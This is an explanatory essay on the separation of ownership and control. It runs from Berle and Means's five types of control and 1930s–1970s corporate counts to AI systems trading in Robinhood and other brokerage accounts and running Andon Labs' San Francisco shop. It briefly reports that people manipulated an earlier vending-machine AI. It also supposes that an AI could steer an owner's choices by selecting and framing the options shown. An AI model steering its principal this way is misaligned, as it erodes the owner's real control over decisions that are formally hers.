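# Separation of Ownership and Control, from Berle and Means to Delegation to AI

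## What is control, if it is neither owning nor managing?

Ownership and control of a company are separated when its owners do not hold the main powers over it. The phrase "separation of ownership and control" goes back to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They argued that the shareholders of the largest American companies had become too many and too scattered to direct what they owned, and that this power had passed to other people. Economists, lawyers and accountants have disagreed ever since about how to tell who controls a company. The question now extends to AI systems, which make some of the daily decisions about other people's money.

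A company raises money by selling shares. A share normally gives its holder a claim on a fraction of the company's profits and value (cash-flow rights) and a vote (the most common kind of control rights, meaning formal power over decisions). Someone with 100 of a company's 1,000 shares collects a tenth of any dividend and casts a tenth of the votes, unless the company has issued shares whose voting rights are out of proportion to their cash-flow rights. Shareholders elect a board of directors, usually once a year, and the directors select the managers. Shareholders do not vote on matters such as prices or factory sites. A shareholder who dislikes the result can vote against the directors or sell, according to *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Few shareholders travel to the shareholder meeting, and most of those who vote do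 so by proxy, which means authorising somebody else to cast their votes.

### Interest, power and action

Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, credits Means with the statistical half of Berle and Means's book. Means had also worked out the book's central concept a year earlier, in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931). Economists of the time recognised two groups in a business, owners and managers, but Means thought there were more.

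He began with the two familiar groups, distinguishing ownership, which is a position, from management, which is an activity. An owner who does nothing about his business still owns it, but it is hard to call somebody a manager who has never done anything. An owner who hires a foreman or gives him orders is, to that extent, managing.

Means then divided the ordinary idea of ownership into an interest in the enterprise and powers over it. People had seldom distinguished the two because the same person usually had both. He defined an interest as a relationship that gives someone grounds to expect that others will run the business at least partly for his benefit, whether or not a court would enforce the expectation. In his example, a child inherits a business. The child has a very large interest in it and almost no power over it, while the guardian has great power and perhaps little interest.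 People naturally say that the child owns the business and the guardian controls it. The example could also include a hired manager who opens the shop every morning, orders the stock and answers to the guardian. Means called the three relations "ownership or interest, control or power, and management or action".

In a loose sense, everyone involved with a company has some power over it. The office boy has a little, the tax authorities have some, and a bank that lends to the firm may have a good deal. Means therefore reserved the term "control" for the major powers, though he admitted that no sharp line separates major from minor unless someone draws one for a special purpose.

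Means identified who holds the major powers by looking at how those powers take effect. In a corporation they work mostly through the management, particularly the board, so control lies, for practical purposes, with whoever has "the actual power to select the board of directors", or a majority of it. This power is "actual" whether it comes from a legal right to most of the votes or from pressure that decides whom the voters choose. Means allowed one exception, a bank that dictates policy to a company deep in its debt without choosing any directors.

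With this test, an observer only has to ask who could replace the people who make decisions, which is much less work than tracing thousands of decisions back to their origin. But the power to replace them may go unused for decades. From outside, a controlling shareholder who is content with the management looks much like one who has lost control of it.

### Five types of control

Means sorted control into five types, which he later used to classify the 200 largest American companies. The first three have a legal basis because each depends on a right to vote the majority of the voting stock, while the other two exist in practice without that right.

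| Type | Who can choose the board | Basis | Example, around 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | A person or small group with practically all the shares | Law | Ford Motor Company |
| Majority control | A person or small group with more than half the shares | Law | Rare among the largest companies |
| Control through a legal device | Whoever commands most votes without owning most of the company | Law | Pennroad Corporation |
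| Minority control | A large shareholder who can attract other owners' proxies | Fact | Standard Oil of Indiana |
| Management control | The existing management, through the proxies it collects | Fact | Pennsylvania Railroad |

Majority control already separates ownership from control for the minority owners. A holder of 51 percent has nearly all the powers of a sole owner, though amending the charter or winding up the company may need more than a simple majority. The holders of the other 49 percent keep their share of the profits but lose most of their power.

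Legal devices such as chains of holding companies, non-voting shares, and voting trusts widen the gap further. In a voting trust, shareholders hand their stock to trustees, who vote all of it, and receive certificates that entitle them to the dividends. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad used one when they organised the Pennroad Corporation, a company worth ninety million dollars. They placed its stock in a trust and invited the railroad's shareholders to buy the certificates. The buyers supplied the capital but could not have chosen the board even if they had all agreed. Means had some respect for voting trusts because the trustees hold their power openly and accept definite obligations with it, while other holders of control may be unknown to the public and have accepted no obligations.

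Factual control is looser and more exposed to accident, but Means thought it grows more secure as a company grows and its shares spread among more owners, until only something like a revolution can dislodge it. The types of control can also be combined. The managers of Baltimore's gas and electric company, worried by a growing minority shareholder, set up a voting trust, broke up the minority's position, and dissolved the trust after a year. They then controlled the company as they had before.

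### Standard Oil of Indiana, 1929

Minority control depends on other people's votes. The large shareholder combines his own block with enough proxies from scattered owners to make a majority. A challenger must either buy a majority, which is close to impossible in a giant company, or ask tens of thousands of shareholders for their proxies at his own expense. The side already in control can charge its campaign to the company. Minority control works smoothly as long as the large shareholder and the management agree.

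At Standard Oil of Indiana, the controlling shareholder and the chairman fell out. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of the voting stock, counting the shares of family members and charities, and had been in substantial control for years. The chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart, had built the company into one of the largest in the world. In *“Battle of the Century” in Whiting*, a local history, Banik (2020) recounts how a Senate inquiry tied Stewart to a shell company through which four oilmen bought crude at $1.50 a barrel and resold it to their own firms at $1.75, keeping the difference. Rockefeller asked Stewart to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next election of directors.

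The result was a proxy fight, in which two sides compete for the shareholders' authority to vote. Time magazine expected only a handful of the 58,000 stockholders to attend the meeting on 7 March 1929, but expected practically all stockholders to be represented by a proxy for one side or the other. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the shareholders. Stewart had the support of the whole board, courted the 16,000 employees who owned stock, and benefited from a 50 percent stock dividend the company declared midway through the campaign.

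Rockefeller's side cast 5,519,210 shares against Stewart, or 65 percent of the votes cast and 59 percent of all the votes outstanding. Stewart received 2,954,986. Banik reports that Stewart's supporters outnumbered Rockefeller's by roughly two to one, but votes were counted by share rather than by person.

Rockefeller's own 14.5 percent came to about 1.35 million shares, so for every share of his own, other owners brought about three to his side. Means placed the case near the boundary between minority and management control, because if Stewart had won, the company would have had to be classed as controlled by a management with hardly any ownership. He also doubted that another man with 15 percent, but without the Rockefeller name and fortune, could have won. A single contest cannot show how much of the victory was due to Rockefeller's shares rather than to Rockefeller himself. It does show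 that a longtime controlling shareholder could not be sure of his control until he had to use it.

### The Pennsylvania Railroad and the proxy committee

The Pennsylvania Railroad had no large shareholder like Rockefeller. A committee of the House of Representatives had studied its ownership with unusual care, looking behind the names of brokers and nominees to find the real owners. At the end of 1929 the largest holder, a savings and loan association for the railroad's own employees, had 0.34 percent of the stock. The second largest had 0.20 percent, and the 20 largest together had 2.7 percent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 percent.

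Means looked for control in the annual election of directors. A shareholder could stay away, attend and vote, or sign a proxy. Attending with a few hundred shares out of more than eleven million changed nothing, so in practice shareholders either did not vote or signed a proxy, which transferred their vote to a proxy committee. The existing management appointed that committee, the committee elected the directors, and the directors kept the management in place. The managers could therefore name their own successors while owning almost none of the company. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, in which the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

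The railroad's managers had no legal right to this position. They kept it because nobody organised the shareholders, who held the votes by law. Shareholders elsewhere did sometimes organise. In 1929, a minority group threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who were accused of trying to turn their customers into vegetarians.

The ownership figures for the railroad are about as good as such figures get, and they show that no shareholder could dominate it. It is reasonable to infer from the voting procedure that the managers therefore controlled it, but they had not faced a test like the one at Standard Oil.

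The proxy process is still recognisable. Management sends shareholders a proxy card asking for authority to vote their shares, and federal rules require it to be accompanied by a proxy statement describing the matters up for a vote, as the SEC's *Annual Meetings and Proxy Requirements* (2024) explains. A shareholder's silence counts for less than it once did, because brokers generally may no longer vote customers' shares in board elections without instructions, according to the SEC's *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*.

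In September 2025 the SEC's staff allowed the oil company ExxonMobil to collect standing instructions from individual investors to vote as its board recommends. The law firm Skadden describes the programme as a response to low turnout among these investors. An ordinary proxy covers one meeting, whereas these instructions continue indefinitely (Mondaq, *Exxon Mobil Introduces Investor Voting Program to Increase Retail Participation*). Investors can exclude contested board elections and major mergers from the instruction, leave the programme at no cost, or override the instruction by voting at a meeting (GableGotwals, *Exxon Retail Shareholder Voting Program*, 2025). Investors who enrol can therefore still object, but their votes support the board by default.

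The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposes to give companies more discretion in voting the proxies they hold when a shareholder raises a proposal that is not in the company's own materials. Individual shareholders could withhold that discretion for their own shares.

### What delegation costs

Means asked where power lies. He did not put a price on its distance from ownership, and the standard way of doing so came 45 years later. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, use the term agency relationship for a contract in which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to act for her and leaves some of the decisions to him. If both look after their own welfare, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of three items:

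- what the principal spends on monitoring, which includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation;
- what the agent spends on bonding, meaning guarantees that he will not harm the principal or will compensate her if he does;
- the residual loss, which is the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

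Suppose an owner pays $3,000 a year to have the books of her shop checked, the manager pays $1,000 for insurance against his own misconduct, and his choices still leave her $6,000 worse off than the best choices would have. The agency costs total $10,000. She may be right to accept them if closer checking would cost more than it saved.

Jensen and Meckling regard the relationship between shareholders and managers as a pure case of agency. This fits the Pennsylvania Railroad a little awkwardly, because their definition starts with a principal who engages an agent, and the railroad's shareholders had engaged nobody in any practical sense. Agency costs can also be high where owners have control and low where they do not. A sole owner with a careless manager bears high agency costs but has complete control, since she can dismiss him at any time. The scattered owners of a company with a conscientious,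 self-perpetuating board may bear low agency costs and have no control at all. A company's results are therefore weak evidence of whether its owners control it.

Fama and Jensen (1983) divide the work more finely, into initiating, ratifying, implementing and monitoring decisions. They argue that organisations in which one group bears the risk and another decides survive partly because they separate ratifying and monitoring from initiating and implementing. Initiating and implementing decisions is close to what Means called management, and ratifying and monitoring them is one way to exercise control over it.

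### When the manager is an AI system

When a woman lets an AI system trade in her investment account, she is the owner because she takes the gains and losses, and the system is the manager because it chooses and places the trades. The permissions she grants set what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the scope of the delegation. Very broad permissions hand over a great deal of management, but permissions do not determine who has control.

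On paper she has it, because the authority of such a system derives from the account holder, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out, and she can presumably withdraw what she has granted. That puts her in a better position than the child with the guardian, but the shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad also had a right on paper. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. An AI system that selects the options its user sees and frames the trade-offs between them can steer her choice without any right to make it, an advantage similar to that of the managers who drew up the proxy card.

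The comparison with the railroad is limited, because management control there depended on the difficulty of organising many small owners, and a woman with one account has nobody to organise. If she has lost control, it must be for another reason. For instance, she may no longer be able to judge the trades, or she may have no workable way to leave the AI provider, the company that supplies and updates the system. In the second case, the provider might have control rather than the system. The system's daily decisions are evidence only that it manages the account. Showing that it also has control would require separate evidence that she could not, in practice, take those decisions back.

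## What do AI systems decide about invested money today?

An owner can now have an AI system trade for her through an ordinary broker. On 27 May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, to their accounts, and the German firm Scalable Capital did something similar in August. Professional fund managers also use AI systems, though mostly for more routine work than choosing investments. A start-up called Andon Labs has gone further and put an AI system in charge of a whole shop.

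### An AI system in a brokerage account

A Robinhood customer first links her chosen AI system to the broker through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. She then opens a separate account and puts money into it. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that the AI system can use only that money. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the system with one tap.

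According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the AI system can read the balances, positions and order history of all her Robinhood accounts but can place orders only in the separate one. In June 2026 the functions listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* included looking up prices and simulating, placing and cancelling orders for shares. None of the listed functions let the AI system withdraw money or vote the shares it had bought. Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency, according to the comparison site Finder, but AI systems cannot transfer or lend the crypto.

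Whether a trade needs the customer's approval depends on her settings and on whether the AI system runs inside the broker's app. If she has told the AI system to act without asking, it can trade without her confirmation. In September 2026 Robinhood announced a version that runs inside its own app, where the customer picks a model and approvals are on by default (Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*). For outside AI systems, Finder reports that the broker is still gradually rolling out its approval step. A customer without that step can tell the AI system to show her each order first, but she then depends on it to follow the instruction. The restriction to the separate account is more reliable because the broker enforces it whatever the AI system does.

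The same permission can hand over very different amounts of judgement. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a particular stock whenever its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day. The customer has already made the decision, and the AI system carries it out. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. In that case the AI system chooses the companies, and presumably how much of each to buy, unless the customer approves each order.

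Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* contains the terms on which Robinhood employees tested the in-app version before its release, so the public terms may differ. A tester could set up automations that ran as often as every minute, or up to 390 times in a regular American trading session, and each run could place one or more trades. With approvals off, an automation could keep trading unattended until the tester paused or deleted it. Switching it off prevented new orders but did not cancel those Robinhood had already received.

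The customer's deposit is the main limit on her losses, but the test terms allowed accounts that borrow to trade, and a tester with such an account could lose more than the original investment. Robinhood also warns customers of the public product that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. A notification for each trade is useful when there are three trades a week, but it is less clear how an owner would use hundreds of them in an afternoon.

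A customer who brings her own AI system can change the model by connecting a different one. As far as the broker is concerned, then, she has a workable way to leave her AI provider, but she cannot stop the provider from updating the model she has chosen. In the employee test, Robinhood chose the model, which Anthropic operated, and kept the right to change the provider after giving notice. The public in-app version lets the customer choose the model.

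Robinhood holds customers responsible for trades that an AI system chooses. It tells them that "all investment decisions are yours", including those behind trades they never saw, and that they bear all the risk. Robinhood also states that it does not supervise or audit the AI systems, though its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the AI system did if there is a dispute. The statement about decisions assigns liability, but it is often untrue as a description of who picked the stocks.

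### How much money is involved

Robinhood has published more figures than most. The Information reports that the company had 27.7 million customers, who had opened more than 70,000 accounts for AI systems by early July. By its September conference, Robinhood put the number of customers with such accounts at about 200,000 and their trading at more than $1.6 billion, according to Finder. On the October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said the accounts held more than $250 million, and the company reported nearly $400 billion in total platform assets. Both figures appear in a Chinese version of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

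The accounts open to AI systems held about 6 cents of every $100 at Robinhood. Dividing $250 million by 200,000 customers gives roughly $1,250 each, though the two counts are about a month apart. Trading reached $1.6 billion within about four months, more than six times the $250 million held in October. But the $1.6 billion is notional volume, which can count an option at the value of the shares it refers to, so the ratio may exaggerate how fast the money turned over.

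Even these small amounts overstate how much customers delegate, because they include customers who approve every order as well as those who approve none. A Robinhood vice president, Abhishek Fatehpuria, told The Information that some customers appeared to use the accounts mainly for research. Others set AI systems against each other or against their own results.

Fewer figures are available for other brokers. Scalable Capital's customers can link their accounts to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse their holdings and execute trades (Faridi, 2026, *Scalable Capital to Allow AI Agents to Manage Investment Portfolios*). The company has more than a million customers, but that total includes those who haven't linked an AI system. In the United States, Webull also lets customers connect their own AI system, and it allows trading in futures, which Robinhood does not yet (Finder). The American head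 of Moomoo, another broker, who has a commercial interest in the service, expects AI systems to do a significant part of the trading on its platform by the end of 2026.

Other firms do not let AI systems trade unattended. The start-up Podium Markets built an assistant called Ivy that studies a customer's holdings at several brokers and proposes trades, but the customer must approve each one. Stenlund (2026) cautions in *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel* that phrases such as "high risk" or "aggressive growth" can mean several things, and that an AI system may act on a meaning the investor did not intend.

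### Professional managers

Clients delegate the investment of their money to a professional management firm, which may then delegate part of that work to an AI system. The firm can switch off or replace the system, while a client's usual remedy is to withdraw their money.

Most firms seem to delegate fairly little to AI systems. Angelo Calvello reports in his *Institutional Investor* column, *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used*, that most managers who advertise AI systems use them to make operations more efficient and don't let them make investment decisions on their own. His exception is Smart Wealth, a Swiss asset manager whose AI systems make forecasts and build portfolios. Calvello is an unpaid adviser to the firm, which gave him unusual access but also a reason to think well of it.

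The founder of Smart Wealth, Miró Mitev, had built an earlier version at a European industrial conglomerate in the early 2000s. His team had automated the forecasting of energy supply and demand, then adapted the system to the company's pension fund, where it forecast asset prices and adjusted the portfolio to meet future pension payments. According to Institutional Investor, no person intervened when the system made its decisions. The conglomerate later licensed the technology to banks including JPMorgan and Nomura. If this account is right, institutions were letting software choose investments two decades before anyone connected a chatbot to a brokerage account. In 2026, this kind of delegation became available to anyone with a few hundred dollars.

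The Swedish broker Avanza presented a regulated service, Avanza Sigma, in August 2026. An algorithm chooses individual shares within a strategy that the client has selected. Colliander (2026), in *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, gives the minimum investment as one million kronor and the annual fee as 0.55 to 0.85 percent, or 5,500 to 8,500 kronor on the minimum. Avanza must assess whether the service suits the client, handle complaints and answer for how it manages the money, while a Robinhood customer is responsible for most of this herself.

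No regulator or industry body appears to publish how much professionally managed money AI systems invest without a person approving the trades.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, run by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, gives AI systems businesses to operate and watches what happens. In an earlier trial with Anthropic, an AI system ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It ordered the stock, set the prices and was supposed to make a profit, but people quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

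The company then rented a shop in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026 as Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease and let an AI system named Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space (blooloop's *Andon Market*). Luna had a budget of $100,000 and a corporate credit card. NDTV's *Andon Market* lists the lease among the things Luna received, but Andon Labs signed it, so the landlord would presumably seek any unpaid rent from Andon Labs.

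Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the AI agent Luna decided what to sell in a shop and at what price. Luna also advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by telephone, and the shop had two human employees. A post on the shop's website in Luna's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions a book club and consignment deals with local artists, all within the first 13 days. An AI system's account of its own work is poor evidence of how well the deals went, but it gives an idea of how much Luna could start without being told to.

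Andon Labs has since used a similar arrangement for cafés. Fortune (2026) describes one AI system that directs several others, which handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. When a café needed a barista, the directing system screened applications, held interviews and made job offers by itself. Petersson says there are zero human "decision-makers", but Andon Labs built in protections for the workers, so people set at least some of the limits in advance.

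Luna did nearly all of the shop's management, but by Means's test it did not control the shop, or at least its control is unproven. Andon Labs supplied the money, holds the lease and built the AI system, so it could presumably cancel the card, change the model or close the shop whenever it liked. Founders and reporters have described Luna's position in grander terms. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reports that Luna has "complete control of the shop".

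Backlund told ABC News that the founders delegated so much because they wanted to learn how AI models behave in situations that will become common. An owner who needed the income would probably have kept tighter control, particularly over a shop that had taken in only about $2,000 by that spring, according to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*.

### Four degrees of delegation

These cases fit on a rough scale, according to what the owner still has to do before her money moves.

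| Degree | What the AI system does | If the owner does nothing | Examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Analyses and suggests | No trade | Robinhood customers who use it only for research |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an order and waits | No trade | Podium Markets' Ivy; Robinhood's in-app default |
| Acts within limits and reports | Places orders, then notifies the owner | The trade goes ahead | Robinhood with approvals off |
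| Acts and changes its own methods | Also revises how it chooses | Trades go ahead on a basis the owner may not know | Andon Market, for business methods |

The largest change comes when an AI system stops asking for the owner's approval and only notifies the owner of its trades. The owner's silence then lets a trade go ahead instead of stopping it, so an owner who stops paying attention to a Robinhood account with approvals off has in effect agreed to every trade the system makes. Silence also becomes a form of consent for shareholders who enrol in ExxonMobil's voting programme.

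The fourth degree is harder to define because "methods" covers several things. Luna could change its range of goods and its prices. The AI system in Robinhood's employee test kept a memory drawn from the tester's account and past conversations. This memory affected what the system did later, and the tester could ask to see it and correct it. Even a modest system like this may therefore drift from the behaviour its owner first approved. Replacing the underlying model is a bigger change. In the brokerage accounts, the customer, the broker or the AI provider makes that choice. At Andon Market, Andon Labs presumably does.

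A person can also move along the scale within a minute by changing one setting, so the scale describes an account at a particular moment. It measures only management, while control depends on who can still change the setting after the AI system has run for a year and the owner has forgotten how the strategy works.

### What regulators have warned about

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, named AI systems that act on their own as a new risk in its 2026 oversight report. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports FINRA's concerns that these systems might act without human approval, exceed what the user intended and make decisions that are hard to follow. Finder describes this as a risk for FINRA's member firms to govern. It is unclear how far that duty covers an AI system that a customer brings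 and the broker declines to supervise. In June, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC chairman to explain by 31 July how anyone oversees this kind of trading.

Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, gave its warning earlier, in March 2025, together with the European Securities and Markets Authority. It concerned taking investment advice from AI, the lowest degree on the scale. Public AI tools have no duty to act in the customer's interest, and their advice can look tailor-made even though the rules that protect a licensed adviser's customers do not cover it. In a Finansinspektionen survey, one in three people in their twenties could imagine basing decisions about long-term savings on such advice.

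The warning applies more strongly to an AI system that also places the orders, but Colliander points out that Finansinspektionen is not responsible for supervising systems that savers set up themselves. Finansinspektionen is preparing to examine financial firms' AI systems when the European Union's rules for high-risk AI take effect. A Swedish saver whose own AI system buys the same shares that Avanza Sigma would have bought gets no suitability assessment and has no licensed manager to complain to if the purchases turn out to be a mistake.

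## How many large companies are run by managers rather than owners?

Berle and Means based their claim that managers had taken power from owners on Means's study of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. Means sorted the companies into his five types of control and found that managers controlled 44 percent of them. Later researchers, using other lists and better data, found shares ranging from 15 to 85 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in how large a shareholding had to be before researchers counted its owner as in control.

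### The count of 1929

The list for the end of 1929 had 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies, which together held nearly half the assets of all American companies outside finance. Means called a company private if a compact group owned 80 percent or more of it, and majority-controlled if the group owned less than that but more than half. The boundary between minority control and management control was harder to place, and he drew it at roughly 20 percent of the votes. If the largest holder had between 5 and 20 percent, he usually classed the company as under the joint control of that holder and the management. In the final count, he counted such a company as half minority-controlled and half management-controlled.

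Means departed from the 20 percent threshold when other evidence suggested that an owner had control. The financial press reported that the du Pont family held 14 percent of the United States Rubber Company, and a du Pont director had become its president, so Means classified the company as minority-controlled.

Companies often held blocks of shares in other companies, so Means also looked for who ultimately controlled each company. If the Pennsylvania Railroad had owned 30 percent of a smaller line, it would have been that line's immediate controller. But managers controlled the Pennsylvania, so Means would have classified the smaller line as under management control too. The managers in control would have been the Pennsylvania's, and they might have supervised the smaller line's own managers closely.

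By this method, managers had ultimate control of 44 percent of the companies and 58 percent of their combined assets. Another 21 percent of the companies were controlled through legal devices. Owners with a large minority, a majority or nearly all of the shares controlled 34 percent.

Berle and Means had direct evidence for few of the companies they classed as management-controlled. Their book lists 88½ such companies, but Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, found that only 21 met the plain test of having no shareholder with 20 percent or more. For the rest, Berle and Means either could not tell who was in control and presumed it was management, or traced control through a corporate shareholder.

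Means called some of his classifications "careful guesses". He had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, and for some of the others he relied on what Wall Street generally believed. The railroads are the best-documented companies on the list. Means had classified an earlier list before Congress published its report on railroad ownership, and the report contradicted almost none of his judgements. He had no such check on the industrial companies. He also suspected that joint control was more common than his figures showed, and that even insiders often did not know which of several groups was dominant.

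### Two readings of the 1930s

From 1935, companies listed on a stock exchange had to disclose the shares held by their directors, their officers and anyone with 10 percent or more. The economist Robert A. Gordon found these figures for 155 of Berle and Means's 200 companies. In 1938 he reported that these holders owned a combined 18 percent of the average company, and less than 10 percent in 86 of the 155. He concluded that the separation of ownership and control had gone far. Because the holders might not have voted together, a low total is better evidence against owner control than a high total would have been for it.

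Congress and President Roosevelt then set up the Temporary National Economic Committee to investigate the concentration of economic power. SEC staff working for the committee obtained the names of the 20 largest holders of each stock issue in the 200 largest companies. They also sent about 500 questionnaires to find the real owners behind trusts, nominees and family holding companies. They counted relatives as one group, although they knew the Florida branch of the du Ponts had been feuding with the rest of the family.

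The SEC's *The Distribution of Ownership in the 200 Largest Nonfinancial Corporations* (1940) grades minority control by the size of the shareholder's block. The staff thought a block of 30 to 50 percent was practically as good as a majority. They called 10 to 30 percent a substantial minority. A block under 10 percent could give control only if the other shares were widely scattered and the chief officers cooperated.

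The staff found a controlling group of owners in about 140 of the 200 companies. Families controlled about 40 percent of the 200, and other corporations about 30 percent. The remaining 60 or so had no visible centre of ownership control, but the staff warned that someone might still control them. The chief officers might do so through the proxy voting system, or investment bankers and trust companies might have considerable influence.

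Gordon reanalyzed the same data in a 1945 book and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He removed 21 companies in which another corporation held a majority, and three railroads that other railroads had leased. Of the remaining 176, 118 had a dominant group of shareholders, according to the SEC. But in 60 of the 118, the group held less than 30 percent, and in 33 of those 60 it consisted of two or more families or corporations. Gordon concluded that a small, compact group controlled probably less than a third of the 176 through the size of its own holdings. Excluding all 60 leaves 58 companies, or 33 percent.

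Gordon accepted the SEC's figures on who owned the shares but disagreed about whether two founding families vote together, and whether a fifth or a quarter of the votes is enough for control. The shareholder lists could not settle either question. Rockefeller's 14.5 percent had been enough to control Standard Oil of Indiana, but only after he won a proxy fight. Dennis Leech later used the same holdings to calculate voting power instead of applying a fixed ownership threshold.

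### One company, several verdicts

In 1959 the economist Edward Mason wrote that almost everyone agreed that managers controlled the large corporation and chose their own successors. Robert Larner tested this in 1966 by repeating Berle and Means's count with data for 1963. He lowered the share of stock an owner needed to count as being in control from 20 to 10 percent, which should have produced fewer management-controlled companies. But he found more of them than Berle and Means had, 169 of the 200 largest companies, or 85 percent. He described the managerial revolution as "close to complete".

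Three years later Jean-Marie Chevalier published a count of the 200 largest manufacturers, in which a shareholder needed only a 5 percent stake and representation on the board to count as controlling a company. He put 80 of them, or 40 percent, under management control. (Cheffins and Bank's working paper prints 30, a misprint that doesn't match the percentage it gives.) Philip Burch applied a similar rule to individuals and families. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb counted any single party with 5 percent as in control, and Edward Herman required a group that he judged to be in control to hold 5 percent.

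A hypothetical company, Harrow Tools, illustrates how much the rules matter. Its largest shareholder has 7 percent of the votes and a seat on the board. Thousands of people hold the rest, none with more than 1 percent.

| Study and date of its data | What makes an owner the controller | Companies without an owner in control | Who controls Harrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, 1929 | Roughly 20 percent; 5 to 20 percent usually means joint control | 88½ of 200 (44 percent), not counting legal devices | Half the shareholder, half the managers |
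| SEC, 1937–39 | No fixed minimum; other signs, such as a role in management, also count | 61 of 200 (31 percent) | Depends on her role in management |
| Larner, 1963 | 10 percent | 169 of 200 (85 percent) | The managers |
| Chevalier, 1965 | 5 percent and representation on the board | 80 of 200 (40 percent) | The shareholder |
| Burch, 1965 | 5 percent held by a person or family, and representation on the board | 124 of 300 (41 percent) | The shareholder |
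| Pedersen and Tabb, 1970 | 5 percent held by any single party | 88 of 597 (15 percent) | The shareholder |
| Herman, 1974 | 5 percent held by a control group | 165 of 200 (83 percent) | Depends on whether she counts as a control group |

Harrow is the same company in every row, but it would have added to the evidence for the managerial revolution in Larner's table and to the evidence against it in Chevalier's.

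The choice of threshold depended partly on what data researchers could get. Until 1977, federal rules required companies to name outside shareholders only if they held 10 percent or more. The filings Larner used could therefore omit an investor who held 7 percent and had no role in the company. Chevalier also drew on the financial press and private sources.

Cheffins and Bank suspect that the studies with a 5 percent line would have found managers in control of most companies if they had used 10 percent, though they admit this is speculation. The threshold can't fully explain the different results, because Herman also used 5 percent and his result is close to Larner's. Herman disagreed with Pedersen and Tabb about who should count as a controller. Pedersen and Tabb's single parties probably included bank trust departments, which held shares for customers and seldom challenged managers. Pedersen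 and Tabb also had a separate category for companies whose managers collectively owned at least 5 percent. Adding those companies raises their figure for management control from 15 to 36 percent.

The lists of companies differed too. Chevalier's contained only manufacturers, while Larner's also included railroads and utilities. In the 1930s, SEC staff found family control in nearly a third of manufacturing and merchandising companies but in only three railroads and utilities.

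A 5 percent block can give its owner very little control. Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 percent of the telephone company AT&T, four times as much as the next largest owner held. He argued that this entitled him to representation on the board. But the directors voted the 36 percent of the stock held in the company's own treasury, under a trust agreement, and also held proxies, according to Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*. Pedersen and Tabb's rule would have classified AT&T as controlled by Mackay, even though he was still seeking a seat on its board.

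### From a count to a ruling class

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, argued that capitalism was ending and that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class, in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany as well as in the United States. He also rejected the idea of ownership without control, arguing that the real owner of a factory is whoever controls access to it and has the first claim on what it produces. The Pennsylvania Railroad fits this definition poorly, because its managers controlled the company while its shareholders received the dividends.

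Berle and Means feared that managers who answered to neither the stockholders nor the public would endanger American democracy (Mizruchi 2004, *Berle and Means Revisited*).

The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy replied to the managerial thesis in the 1942 article "The Illusion of the 'Managerial Revolution'". He relied on the committee's finding that owners still controlled most of the largest companies, and he called absentee ownership, as usually understood, largely a fiction. His case depended on the SEC's way of grouping shareholders, which Gordon attacked three years later.

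Niemonen (1982), in *The Effects of Corporate Control on Profit Rates & Dividend Payout Ratios*, reconstructs the more detailed postwar version of the thesis from the work of John Kenneth Galbraith, Daniel Bell and Ralf Dahrendorf, who added to Means's account of scattered shares and proxies. They argued that managers pay for new investment out of retained profits, so bankers cannot attach conditions to it. They also argued that fewer families have heirs competent to run a large firm, that professional skill matters more than inheritance, and that managers care less about profit than owners do because their backgrounds and careers are different.

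Counting shareholdings mainly measures how widely shares are dispersed. It cannot show that managers want different things from owners, or that they form a class. Niemonen studied the 200 largest industrial companies in the 1970s, using several indicators of control, and concluded that the managerial thesis did not describe them accurately. He also rejected major premises of a rival theory that banks were in control.

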